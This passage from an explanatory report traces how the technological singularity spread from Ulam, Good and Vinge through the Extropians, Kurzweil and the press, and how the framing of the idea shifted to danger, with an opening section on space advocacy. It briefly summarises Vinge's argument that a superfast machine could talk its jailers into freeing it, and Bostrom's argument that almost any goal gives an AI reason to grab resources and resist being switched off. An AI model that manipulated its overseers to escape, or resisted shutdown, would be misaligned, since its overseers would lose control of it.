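# How futurist ideas such as the technological singularity reach the public and become campaigns

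## What is a futurist scenario, and what does it mean for one to reach the public?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans make further change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. People have applied it to human history since the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Superhuman machine intelligence became part of the idea later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, only faster.

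A futurist scenario is a connected story about a future that depends on technologies nobody has built yet. People tell such stories to promote that future or to warn of it. The singularity is one example. Others are space colonies and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule. Warnings of nuclear winter or an asteroid strike are similar, though neither disaster requires a new invention. Anyone who wants to turn a scenario into a public cause has to settle what the story is, which is difficult with the singularity because three different ideas share the name.

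### Three ideas called "the singularity"

The oldest of these scenarios is a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good (1965) called an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive before 2000. He also held both of the attitudes that later divided promoters from alarm-raisers. He wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

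In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put Good's reasoning into three steps. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI far beyond any human. Chalmers distinguished this from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers granted that physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity, but he saw little reason to think those limits lie near the human level.

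Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, compared Good's loop to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this comparison, the loop runs away if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out if the average is below one. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion through better software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. New software takes the least time to make, and new chip factories take the most.

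Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's mechanism but used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which prediction fails. At that point, he wrote, people will have to discard their existing models of the world. He noticed that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into what he called an opaque wall across the future. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with chess. To predict exactly where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, would move next, a person would have to play at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can work out what a mind far above the human level would do. Vinge also described routes to the singularity other than a thinking computer. Networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before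 2005 or after 2030.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He illustrated this with a lake whose lily pads keep doubling. When they cover less than one per cent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. Kurzweil estimated that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only about twenty years at the rate of the year 2000. He expected people to make the same amount of progress in the next fourteen years, and again in the seven years after that.

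Kurzweil dated the singularity by extending a curve, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he kept to about 2045, when he expects people to have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and does not predict infinite rates of change. He also expects the merged humans to adapt as they go, which makes his singularity much less forbidding than Vinge's.

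The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, contradict one another in their strong forms. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer power contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The forecast also contradicts Good's intelligence explosion, in which such minds would make progress faster than the old trend. So a speaker who "explains the singularity" may be describing a runaway process, a limit on knowledge or a timetable, and each gives an audience different things to hope for or fear.

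Yudkowsky added a mocking fourth meaning, which he named "apocalyptism". Someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article, picks up none of the three ideas, and concludes that some odd people expect an "unspecified huge nerd thing". The name of an idea can spread widely without its content, so counting the people who have heard the name doesn't show how many know what it means.

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. Chalmers suggested a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do, which is a lower standard. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Kurzweil's hopes are transhumanist, but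 a person can fear superintelligence without sharing any of them. A singularitarian is a person who works to bring about a singularity or to make it turn out well. Kurzweil used the word more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life.

### The runaway machine and the building at the edge of town

From here on, this report uses two examples: a superintelligence that escapes human control, and a data centre (a large building full of computers) that a company plans to build outside a particular town.

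Vinge gave an early argument that people could not keep control of a machine that thinks much faster than they do. He compared it to a person locked in a house, with a narrow data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He thought building rules into the machine would not help much, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour whoever left them out. The argument is ingenious, but before feeling any alarm a listener has to accept that people can build such a machine, that it would want something its makers do not want, and that nobody would manage to stop it.

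The data centre is much easier to imagine. The building does not exist yet, but other data centres do, and a resident can go and see one. The resident can also read the planning application, find out who filed it, and attend the meeting where the council will vote. Data centres are therefore a concrete technology, meaning a product, facility or practice that already exists and that people can see, use, buy or object to.

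The two examples differ in how much an outsider can check and whom the outsider can approach about it. The distinction doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be, although an escaped superintelligence would be far worse than a noisy neighbour. It also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A well-founded forecast about a machine that nobody has built is still a scenario, and residents can be wrong about a building they can see. Both examples may even involve the same building, because a company could run the dangerous system there.

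Parts of a futurist scenario can become concrete while the rest remains speculative. Kurzweil observed that in 2005 his subject was far from most readers' daily lives, but by 2024 he could point to AI systems that tens of millions of people would have tried themselves.

### From hearing to acting

Before an idea becomes a campaign, people have to hear of it, think it possible, care about it, rank it above other concerns, and act on it. The fourth step concerns salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from whether they agree with it in a poll. Popularisation, the spread of an idea from specialists to people with no special interest in it, can succeed and still take people only through the first step or two. Mobilisation means getting people who accept an idea to join, give, vote, lobby or march for it.

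Sociologists have long distinguished between winning people's agreement and getting them to take part. The Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans called the first "consensus mobilization" and the second "action mobilization". Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe action mobilization as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades".

Losses at each step multiply. If half the people at each of the five steps went on to the next, only one person in 32 would act. Real losses are less even, and the best-known measurement comes from the Dutch campaign against American cruise missiles in the 1980s. According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, 74 per cent of the people in the survey sample opposed the missiles and 4 per cent went to the big demonstration against them. Klandermans and Oegema, who ran the study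 and published it in 1987, found four reasons for staying away. Some people did not sympathise. Among those who did, some had not been reached by an organiser, some had heard the appeal but did not feel moved to go, and some meant to go but were prevented by something such as illness or work. Organisers have to address each reason differently, and more persuasion helps with only some of them. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) recall in *Open Closed Mobilization patterns* that nobody whom the organisers had failed to reach took part.

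Some people who firmly intend to act never do. In a later Dutch study of a petition against the missiles, 18.2 per cent of those who had said they would sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8 per cent of those who did not change their minds still failed to sign. Only about 70 of every 100 willing people signed, although signing takes just a minute.

Residents around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had an accident in 1979, had a vivid grievance. But *Micromobilization* reports that 13 per cent of the locals who agreed with the aims of the group opposing the plant's restart took part in its activities. When the other sympathisers were asked why they had not, 26 per cent said they did not know the group existed, 18 per cent named family and personal preoccupations, and only 4 per cent denied that the problem was serious.

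Two cautions apply to these figures. The first is that four per cent of a sample attending one demonstration is a very high turnout by the standards of protest. Klandermans (2015) notes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilisation rarely draws in more than a few per cent of a population. A steep drop between agreement and action is therefore normal, and the same drop in a campaign about superintelligence would not prove that futurist scenarios cannot mobilise anyone. Such a campaign should be compared with other causes at the same step. The second caution is that both cases concerned hardware that people could already see or would soon see.

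Part of the drop occurs because people base their decisions on what they expect others to do. If a cause succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who stayed home, so each person has some reason to leave the work to others. Klandermans adds that people who expect a poor turnout see little point in going, and by staying away they make the expectation come true. People also don't always go through the steps in order. In interviews with 34 women activists, only 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women credited a change of belief, but most of those women changed their beliefs after meeting people already in the movement.

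### What a campaign has to tell people

A frame is the way a message defines a problem, names who is responsible, proposes a remedy and gives a reason to act. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks: diagnosis, remedy (which they call "prognostic" framing) and motive. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, puts the first two as questions: what is the problem and who is to blame, and what should be done?

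The diagnosis for the data centre is short. Residents might object to the noise or the strain on local water and electricity supplies, and they would blame the company that applied and perhaps the councillors who welcomed it. The problem with superintelligence takes longer to state, and people could blame almost anyone, including the companies building AI, their investors, and governments that fear a rival will get there first. This kind of uncertainty has split movements before. Benford and Snow report that American peace groups in the 1980s quarrelled bitterly over the main cause of the nuclear threat, with proposed causes including the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology and a general decline in morality.

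What a campaign blames limits the remedies it can propose. Residents who blame a developer can ask the council to refuse permission at a scheduled meeting. A national law might be enough if one reckless company is to blame for superintelligence, but if the cause is rivalry between states, only an agreement between them will do. Vinge thought no remedy would work. He argued that the advantages of automation are so great that a country which forbids it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A reader who accepts this has no remedy to campaign for, so campaigners who want a halt have to answer his argument first.

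A campaign also has to give people a motive to act. In Benford's study of the nuclear disarmament movement, activists gave one another four kinds of reason: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and acting is a duty. The more they stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they believed they could prevent it, so they relied on duty to keep going. A campaign about superintelligence risks the same problem, because the threat it describes could hardly be more severe and it is hard to show that an ordinary person can help. Opponents of the data centre face a smaller harm but can show much more easily what a person can do about it. They can also draw on a shared identity. Klandermans remarks that when a waste incinerator is planned next to a neighbourhood, the people living there very quickly start to think of themselves as a group.

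A frame also has to be believable, and Benford and Snow suggest that it helps to have evidence people can point to, speakers with standing, and a fit with everyday experience. Most of these favour the data centre. Standing is the exception, because a campaign about a distant danger can recruit speakers who already have it, as the peace groups did when they had a retired admiral and the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg speak at their events. But Benford and Snow offer most of the list as hypotheses, and they note that few researchers had studied frames that failed. One hypothesis they discuss would favour the distant danger. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, proposed that a frame covering more problems can appeal to more kinds of people, provided the problems are plausibly connected. The neighbours of a planned data centre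 may be easy to rouse, but their number is limited, while a runaway superintelligence would threaten everyone.

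## How did the singularity pass from a few specialists to a general audience?

Few people could have come across the idea of the singularity in 1958. Ulam (1958) mentioned an "essential singularity" in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend written for other mathematicians. The sentence is on the fifth page, among recollections of how von Neumann talked, and Ulam did not explain it. It comes between von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and a passage about his sense of humour.

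Later writers gave the sentence much more importance. Kurzweil shortened it, treated it as von Neumann's own words and credited him with two important observations. In *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil*, the futurist George Dvorsky (2010) wrote that von Neumann discussed the subject with Ulam in 1958, but von Neumann had died in 1957.

Good also wrote for specialists. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he traces his paper to a talk at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in 1962 and another at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He published the paper in *Advances in Computers* in 1965. It supplied the mechanism that Ulam's sentence lacked, but only people who followed computer research would have found it.

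### Vinge's name and Vinge's dates

Vinge gave the idea its name and its first large audience. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote an opinion column of about 900 words on it for *Omni*, a magazine of science and science fiction. Its monthly circulation peaked at more than a million in the early 1980s, according to *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of a history of the period. Many readers must have skipped the column, but even a small fraction of them would have outnumbered the readers of *Advances in Computers*.

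Vinge told his readers that the world after smarter-than-human minds would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The comparison requires no mathematics to follow, and it makes ignorance sound like a discovery. It also leaves out Good's reasoning. In the column's best-known passage, Vinge asserts without argument that people will "soon" create such minds, then discusses the problem this creates for novelists. He wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress, or the world would no longer be intelligible.

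Science-fiction writers took up the word "singularity." A character in a story that Marc Stiegler published in *Analog* in 1989 asks, "Have you ever heard of Singularity?" By 1994, before the newspaper coverage began, a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was jokingly describing enthusiasm for the idea as an illness, whose victims excitedly explained that it was pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

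Vinge wrote his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and a slightly different version appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the counterculture. He brought back Good's argument and quoted Ulam, which gave the idea a pedigree. A notice at the top allowed anyone to copy or translate the whole article in any medium. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge notes that he has been told of versions in Belorussian and Punjabi.

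Vinge also gave dates for the singularity. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. That deadline moves forward every time somebody repeats it, so Vinge committed himself to a fixed window, 2005 to 2030. He kept to it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), a progress report to an AI conference. Giving a date that can turn out wrong is good scientific practice, and a date is also much easier to put in a headline.

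Vinge expected the singularity to become a commonplace idea. He thought radical ideas, which had once taken decades to spread through the culture, now took about eighteen months. However, the first big article on the singularity in the business pages of the *New York Times* appeared seventeen years after his essay.

### A few hundred people on a mailing list

The next important audience was the Extropians, a small, mostly American group of programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians who hoped to live indefinitely, copy their minds into computers and leave the planet. Max More and Tom Morrow had started the group's magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and members mostly met on an email list. When Jim McClellan profiled them in *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the *Observer*'s magazine, they had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 or so people checked the list. McClellan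 described their T-shirts, invented surnames and special handshake, which ended in an upward leap.

In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues gave 2035 as the most common guess for the singularity and included a calculation that produces a similar date. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> signals a second. In 1998 the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, which together managed about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so the brain was ahead by a factor of 50,000. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. The calculation is easy to follow and repeat, but it assumes that speed is the main thing computers lack, although Vinge had warned that the software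 would probably involve "lots of false starts".

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on the idea so that it would be properly examined (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson, 1998). Thirteen commented, Vinge replied to them, and the argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list.

The extropians mailing list had fewer readers than *Omni*, but they included many of the people who later brought the singularity to a wider audience. The notable members named in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* include Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a comment on the newsletter of The Roots of Progress, one of the Extropy Institute's founders recalled that the novelist Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in *Accelerando*. The founder is not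 a neutral source on his own influence, but the list's notable members are evidence of it.

Some members wanted to do more than talk. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) set up a separate list where people could propose projects and ask for help and investment. He complained mildly that the Extropians' list kept up "a continuous sheen of futurism". The next year he founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and wrote a publicity plan for it. Although a magazine with a million copies had popularised the singularity, the people who organised around it came from a circle of under a thousand.

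### Kurzweil's book

Ray Kurzweil wrote his best seller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for people who had never heard of Good or Vinge. He began with his boyhood reading about the inventor Tom Swift Jr., and promised that virtual reality and tiny machines would make nearly all of Harry Potter's magic possible, including quidditch. Kurzweil had come to the term "technological singularity" late. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* refers to it in a single footnote, as the journalist Kurt Andersen noted in the *Vanity Fair* article *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

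Kurzweil added a date, 2045, and gave ordinary readers a reason to care about it by promising that people would be able to live as long as they wanted. Vinge had described a wall across the future, which gave readers little to respond to, whereas almost everyone has an opinion about dying. Kurzweil's version lost much of the unease. He called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and gave a chapter to its dangers, but his subtitle was *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and Andersen writes that Vinge was deeply ambivalent while Kurzweil "was only excited".

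### The conferences and the press

The Singularity Institute and Kurzweil held a yearly conference for this readership, the Singularity Summit. It drew more than 800 people to the 92nd Street Y in New York in October 2009, when a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Courtney Boyd Myers's *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence* (2009). By 2011 attendance was about 1,000, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

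The Summit's audience of a thousand was small compared with that of LessWrong, the institute's own discussion website, which had more than 100,000 visitors a month. But its well-known speakers attracted reporters. In the plan, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, lists coverage by *Time*, NPR, *Scientific American*, *Forbes*, *Wired* and the *New York Times*. According to the plan, the Summit was starting to make a profit "while also reaching more people with our message". It also attracted researchers, and founders of AI companies met investors there.

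Kurzweil also promoted his ideas through Singularity University, which he co-founded at a NASA research centre in California. It taught executives and inventors about fast-moving technologies, charging $15,000 for the regular course and $25,000 for ten weeks. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* took these figures from a *New York Times* article of June 2010, which filled two pages of the Sunday business section. The New Atlantis, a magazine often critical of such hopes, found the article credulous and uninformative. It also reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard kept mentioning the article excitedly, simply because it was in the *Times*. The article also reached readers with no special interest in computers. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, quoted its description of humans and machines merging so completely that illness, old age and death would all be "things of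 the past".

People working on the singularity thought the New York Times article about it did not fully represent their work. Salim Ismael (2010), in *The New York Times explained*, complained on the university's behalf that the focus was too narrow and that the real aim was to solve global problems. A reader commenting on *In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday*, a LessWrong post about the article, searched the text for "Yudkowsky" and "Singularity Institute" and found neither. The institute's purpose was to make superintelligence safe, so readers could finish the long, respectful article without learning that such work existed.

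*Time* followed in 2011 with *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*. Kurzweil's actual claim for 2045, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), was that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He had also written that being able to live as long as we want is "subtly different" from living forever, a distinction the headline dropped. In April 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* explained the singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment", when AI becomes as strong as humankind or stronger. This differs from Good's runaway process and Vinge's limit on prediction, and it is not quite Kurzweil's curve, but it referred to a film most readers knew.

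### What made it easy to pass on

By this time people could repeat the idea without understanding it, because Vinge's black hole, the predicted year and Kurzweil's graph were each easy to pass on separately. The graph shows a straight line for what people expect and a curve that starts below it and then rises sharply, with an arrow at the "knee". Readers see in a couple of seconds that they are near the knee and the curve is about to get steep, before they ask what the vertical axis measures, which is labelled "technology capability" and has no units.

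Kurzweil was the recognisable face of the singularity. He had 39 patents and a National Medal of Technology, and Time quoted Bill Gates calling him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. He was the subject of one documentary and the star of another film. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate. Some independent estimates were much lower, but reporters could still call him for comment.

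Science fiction helped a general audience picture the singularity. Anyone who had watched *The Terminator* could already imagine a military computer turning on its makers. *The End Is A.I.*, a 2014 Popular Science article, points out how little these stories explain. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, two defence computers exchange messages and merge into a single all-knowing mind within minutes. In the first *Terminator* film, Skynet just "got smart". Such stories let people imagine the outcome without considering how a machine would become so intelligent, which was the one step Good had argued for. They also let anyone who disliked the conclusion quickly dismiss it as science fiction.

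### "Rapture of the nerds"

Critics appeared as the idea gained publicity. Dvorsky, who was defending the idea, thought this was natural because Kurzweil's first readers had been "already primed" for such speculation and the wider public was not. John Horgan (2010) replied to the *Times* article in *Singularity Schtick*, published on *Scientific American*'s website. He called the movement a cult and its forecast the "rapture of the geeks", after the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world ends. Horgan had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, but he remembered the event as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

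Apart from the insults, Horgan and Kurzweil disagreed about the brain. Kurzweil had reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain must be far simpler than it looks and engineers should be able to copy it. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that the human genome had led to few medical advances in the ten years since its first draft. His objection still counts against the promise of long life, which depends on biology. It weakened the forecast about machines less, because the engineers who made ChatGPT trained a network on enormous quantities of text and did not first have to work out how a brain processes language.

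The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was a friendlier critic in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed with Kurzweil that death is bad and that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature, but he doubted the timing. He wrote that people in his field learn not to estimate when they will solve a problem while much easier problems that come first are still open. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

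Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that AI was far away. He said that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. He also criticized Kurzweil's timetable, since in his view the steady improvement of computer chips can't be used to predict when a research breakthrough will come. Yudkowsky was closer to right than Aaronson, whose guess now looks far too long and was the kind Yudkowsky had warned him against.

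Another of Aaronson's points, aimed at Vinge, has lasted better. Above a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other one, only more slowly. If the same is true of minds, people could follow what a superintelligence did by "playing it in extreme slow motion". Their position would then differ from that of a dog facing a human, which is a common comparison. That may be little comfort to anyone who has to keep up with a superintelligence, but its actions would not be impossible to understand.

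A commenter on the same post, John Armstrong, objected that Kurzweil's graph contains no singularity, because a quantity that grows exponentially never reaches infinity in a finite time. (The graph has no knee either. An exponential grows by the same proportion at every step, and the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on how the axes are drawn.) Aaronson defended the word. If progress comes in exponential bursts, and each burst takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the result is a singularity in the strict sense, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. This defence depends on the bursts continuing to get shorter, which a graph of past progress cannot establish.

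The religious comparison lasted longer than most of these details. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) gave it more serious treatment than it got from the people who used it as a joke. James Hughes was a sociologist who himself ran a transhumanist institute. He traced the hope for perfected bodies and a perfected society from Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecy through the Enlightenment to the Extropians. He found that most singularitarians expected to be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines while others stay behind. Kurzweil had played along with the comparison by including in his book a photograph of himself as a street prophet of the end times. Hughes reports that most believers rejected it angrily. He presumes that one of them added a list of differences to Wikipedia: people cause the singularity, its outcome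 is uncertain and depends on what they do, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers.

Those differences are real, and the comparison with prophecy doesn't show whether machines can improve themselves, since a forecast may appeal to people for the same reasons as a prophecy and still be correct. Horgan used the same point against believers in the singularity when he wrote that clever believers do not make a belief credible. But the comparison is hard to dismiss as an account of how the idea spread, because *Time* chose the part about not dying for its headline.

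Dvorsky worried about a different problem. The public had come to identify the singularity with Kurzweil, so people who were tired of him were dismissing the whole subject. That included the intelligence explosion, which Dvorsky thought was the better definition of the singularity and possibly a matter of survival. He responded with a reading list of other thinkers, but that could not solve the problem of having one famous spokesman.

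### From promise to danger

Accounts of the singularity had included its dangers from the start. In 1993 Vinge named human extinction as one possible result and wrote that it might not be the worst. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. According to Andersen, Joy feared in it that he had become a destroyer of worlds like Robert Oppenheimer. Kurzweil recalls speaking alongside Joy at a 2003 conference where they were almost the only speakers to take exponential change seriously. Both men expected that change, but Kurzweil welcomed it and Joy feared it. In the 2010s the public began to hear more of the fear than of the optimism.

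In 2012 a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a centre at Cambridge to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. The announcement, CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opens with Good and his "last invention". It mistakenly says that his paper appeared in *New Scientist*, a popular magazine that would have given it many more readers. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, a popular retelling, uses Good's phrase as a warning, though he had meant it partly as a boast.

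Most of the change in tone came in 2014. In April *Transcendence* reached cinemas, with Johnny Depp as a dying AI researcher whose wife copies his mind into a computer. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists opened a newspaper article with the film and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In August Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

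Bostrom had belonged to the same small circle as Kurzweil's early readers, but his book was very different from Kurzweil's. He argued that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on what goals it might have, and that nearly any goal, even making paperclips, would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. He kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the word "singularity" because it had picked up so many utopian associations. He also made no promise of immortality and gave no single year that a magazine could put on its cover. He was a professor at Oxford, a university press published the book, and it soon had some extremely famous readers.

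The famous readers publicized the danger as Kurzweil had publicized the promise, and the details were distorted in the same way. When Musk posted a comment about the pace of AI on Edge.org, a website for scientists and writers, *Business Insider* ran it as "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within 5 Years". A blogger at SelfAwarePatterns who passed the story on was "not sure what to make of this one". In *Skeptic* magazine, Peter Kassan remarked on the "theological fervor" of the singularity's name and counted Hawking, Musk, Gates and Kurzweil among those who believed it was coming. He thus grouped Musk, who was warning of a catastrophe, with Kurzweil, who looked forward to eternal life.

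Specialists were slower to accept the idea. John Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. In 2014, *Popular Science* had made the sceptics' case with a list of failed predictions, including one from 1965 by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist who lectured at Singularity University, told the magazine that researchers were not moving towards general AI and were "just building better and better specialized systems". That was a reasonable description of AI at the time. Kurzweil had already objected to this style of argument in *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, where he complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as a program can do it.

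In 2009, people paid $498 a ticket to attend the Summit at the 92nd Street Y. The same venue later hosted a public debate on whether AI was a threat to humanity. The organisers, Open to Debate, advertised it with both the prospect of immortality through "virtual humans" and the question of whether the Terminator could become reality.

Until then, and for several years afterwards, people who had heard of superintelligent machines knew of them mostly from films, magazines or celebrities. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that would write a poem, a cover letter or computer code for anyone who typed in a request. ChatGPT was not superintelligent, and people could use it without believing in superintelligence.

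## How did enthusiasts for space colonies and nanotechnology build public movements?

Spaceflight was a futurist scenario until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By then a few engineers, editors and film-makers had spent five years telling Americans that people would soon travel into space, and many Americans believed them. Promoters of space colonies and molecular nanotechnology later used much the same methods. They attracted a following, but nobody has yet built what they described.

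### Von Braun in a magazine and on television

Wernher von Braun had designed rockets for Germany during the Second World War and then for the United States Army. In November 1951 he attended a symposium on the upper atmosphere in San Antonio, Texas, where he met Cornelius Ryan of *Collier's* magazine and the painter Chesley Bonestell. In March 1952 *Collier's* began a series of articles called "Man Will Conquer Space Soon!", which ran until 1954. According to Gizmodo's *The Great 1952 Space Program*, the magazine was one of the country's four largest general magazines by circulation. Von Braun supplied plans for a space station and Bonestell supplied the pictures. According to the University of Oregon's *Crossing the Last Frontier*, the articles also covered the military advantages of getting into space first.

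Ward Kimball, a director at Disney, read the series and brought von Braun in as an adviser. In *Man in Space*, which aired on 9 March 1955, von Braun presented a four-stage passenger rocket, and Disney's animators showed people making their first trip into space. An estimated 42 million people watched, according to Jim Hill Media. President Eisenhower asked for a print, according to the *Man in Space (television)* entry on the website of D23, Disney's official fan club.

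Americans became much more likely to expect a Moon landing in these years. In 1949 only 15 per cent told Gallup that "men in rockets" would reach the Moon within fifty years, and about five years later 38 per cent did, as Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?*, a CNN review of old polls. In 1957 about 40 per cent expected it within roughly 25 years, although pollsters recorded another 14 per cent of answers as "never, silly". The rise to 38 per cent fits the dates of the magazine series better than those of the Disney programmes, which began only in 1955. But people were also hearing about rockets from other sources. *The Disney-Von Braun Collaboration and Its Influence on Space Exploration* (Wright, 1993) describes an almost insatiable public appetite for science fiction about space after the war, so the polls can't show how much of the change von Braun caused.

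Davey (2013), in *San Antonio & the Genesis of the Collier's Series*, gives von Braun much more credit, suggesting that the articles arguably made the American space programme possible by creating the enthusiasm needed to support such heavy spending. The polls of the 1960s count against this. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that most Americans did not think Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon, was worth its cost. The one exception was a poll taken around the July 1969 landing, when only 53 per cent thought it was. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 per cent believed the government was spending too much on space. Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons and that the public mostly acquiesced.

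The success usually credited to von Braun was in popularising spaceflight. People came to believe it was possible, and a government with its own reasons for wanting rockets paid for it. Early in 1955, only 9 per cent of people surveyed said they would like to go on the first rocket to the Moon.

### O'Neill's seminar question

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, wanted large numbers of ordinary people to live in space. He had reached the final round of astronaut selection in 1967. In the autumn of 1969, worried that his students were growing cynical about science, he asked a small seminar whether the surface of a planet is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. The students calculated that a rotating steel shell in space, loaded with soil and air, could be several miles across. People standing on the inside would feel the spin as weight, and a larger shell can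 turn more slowly to produce the same weight. A cylinder three kilometres in radius would give them their normal weight by turning once every 110 seconds.

Others had imagined space colonies before O'Neill. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American space movement, quotes the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky on orbiting houses for millions of people, but thinks O'Neill did not know of the earlier proposals. O'Neill's contribution was to work out the steps and put numbers to them. Lifting a whole colony off the Earth would take far too much energy, so most of the material would come from the Moon, where gravity is weaker. An electromagnetic catapult called a mass driver would throw the material into space. Workers would assemble the colony at a point such as L5, which trails the Moon by 60 degrees in its orbit and where an object keeps its position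 relative to the Earth and the Moon.

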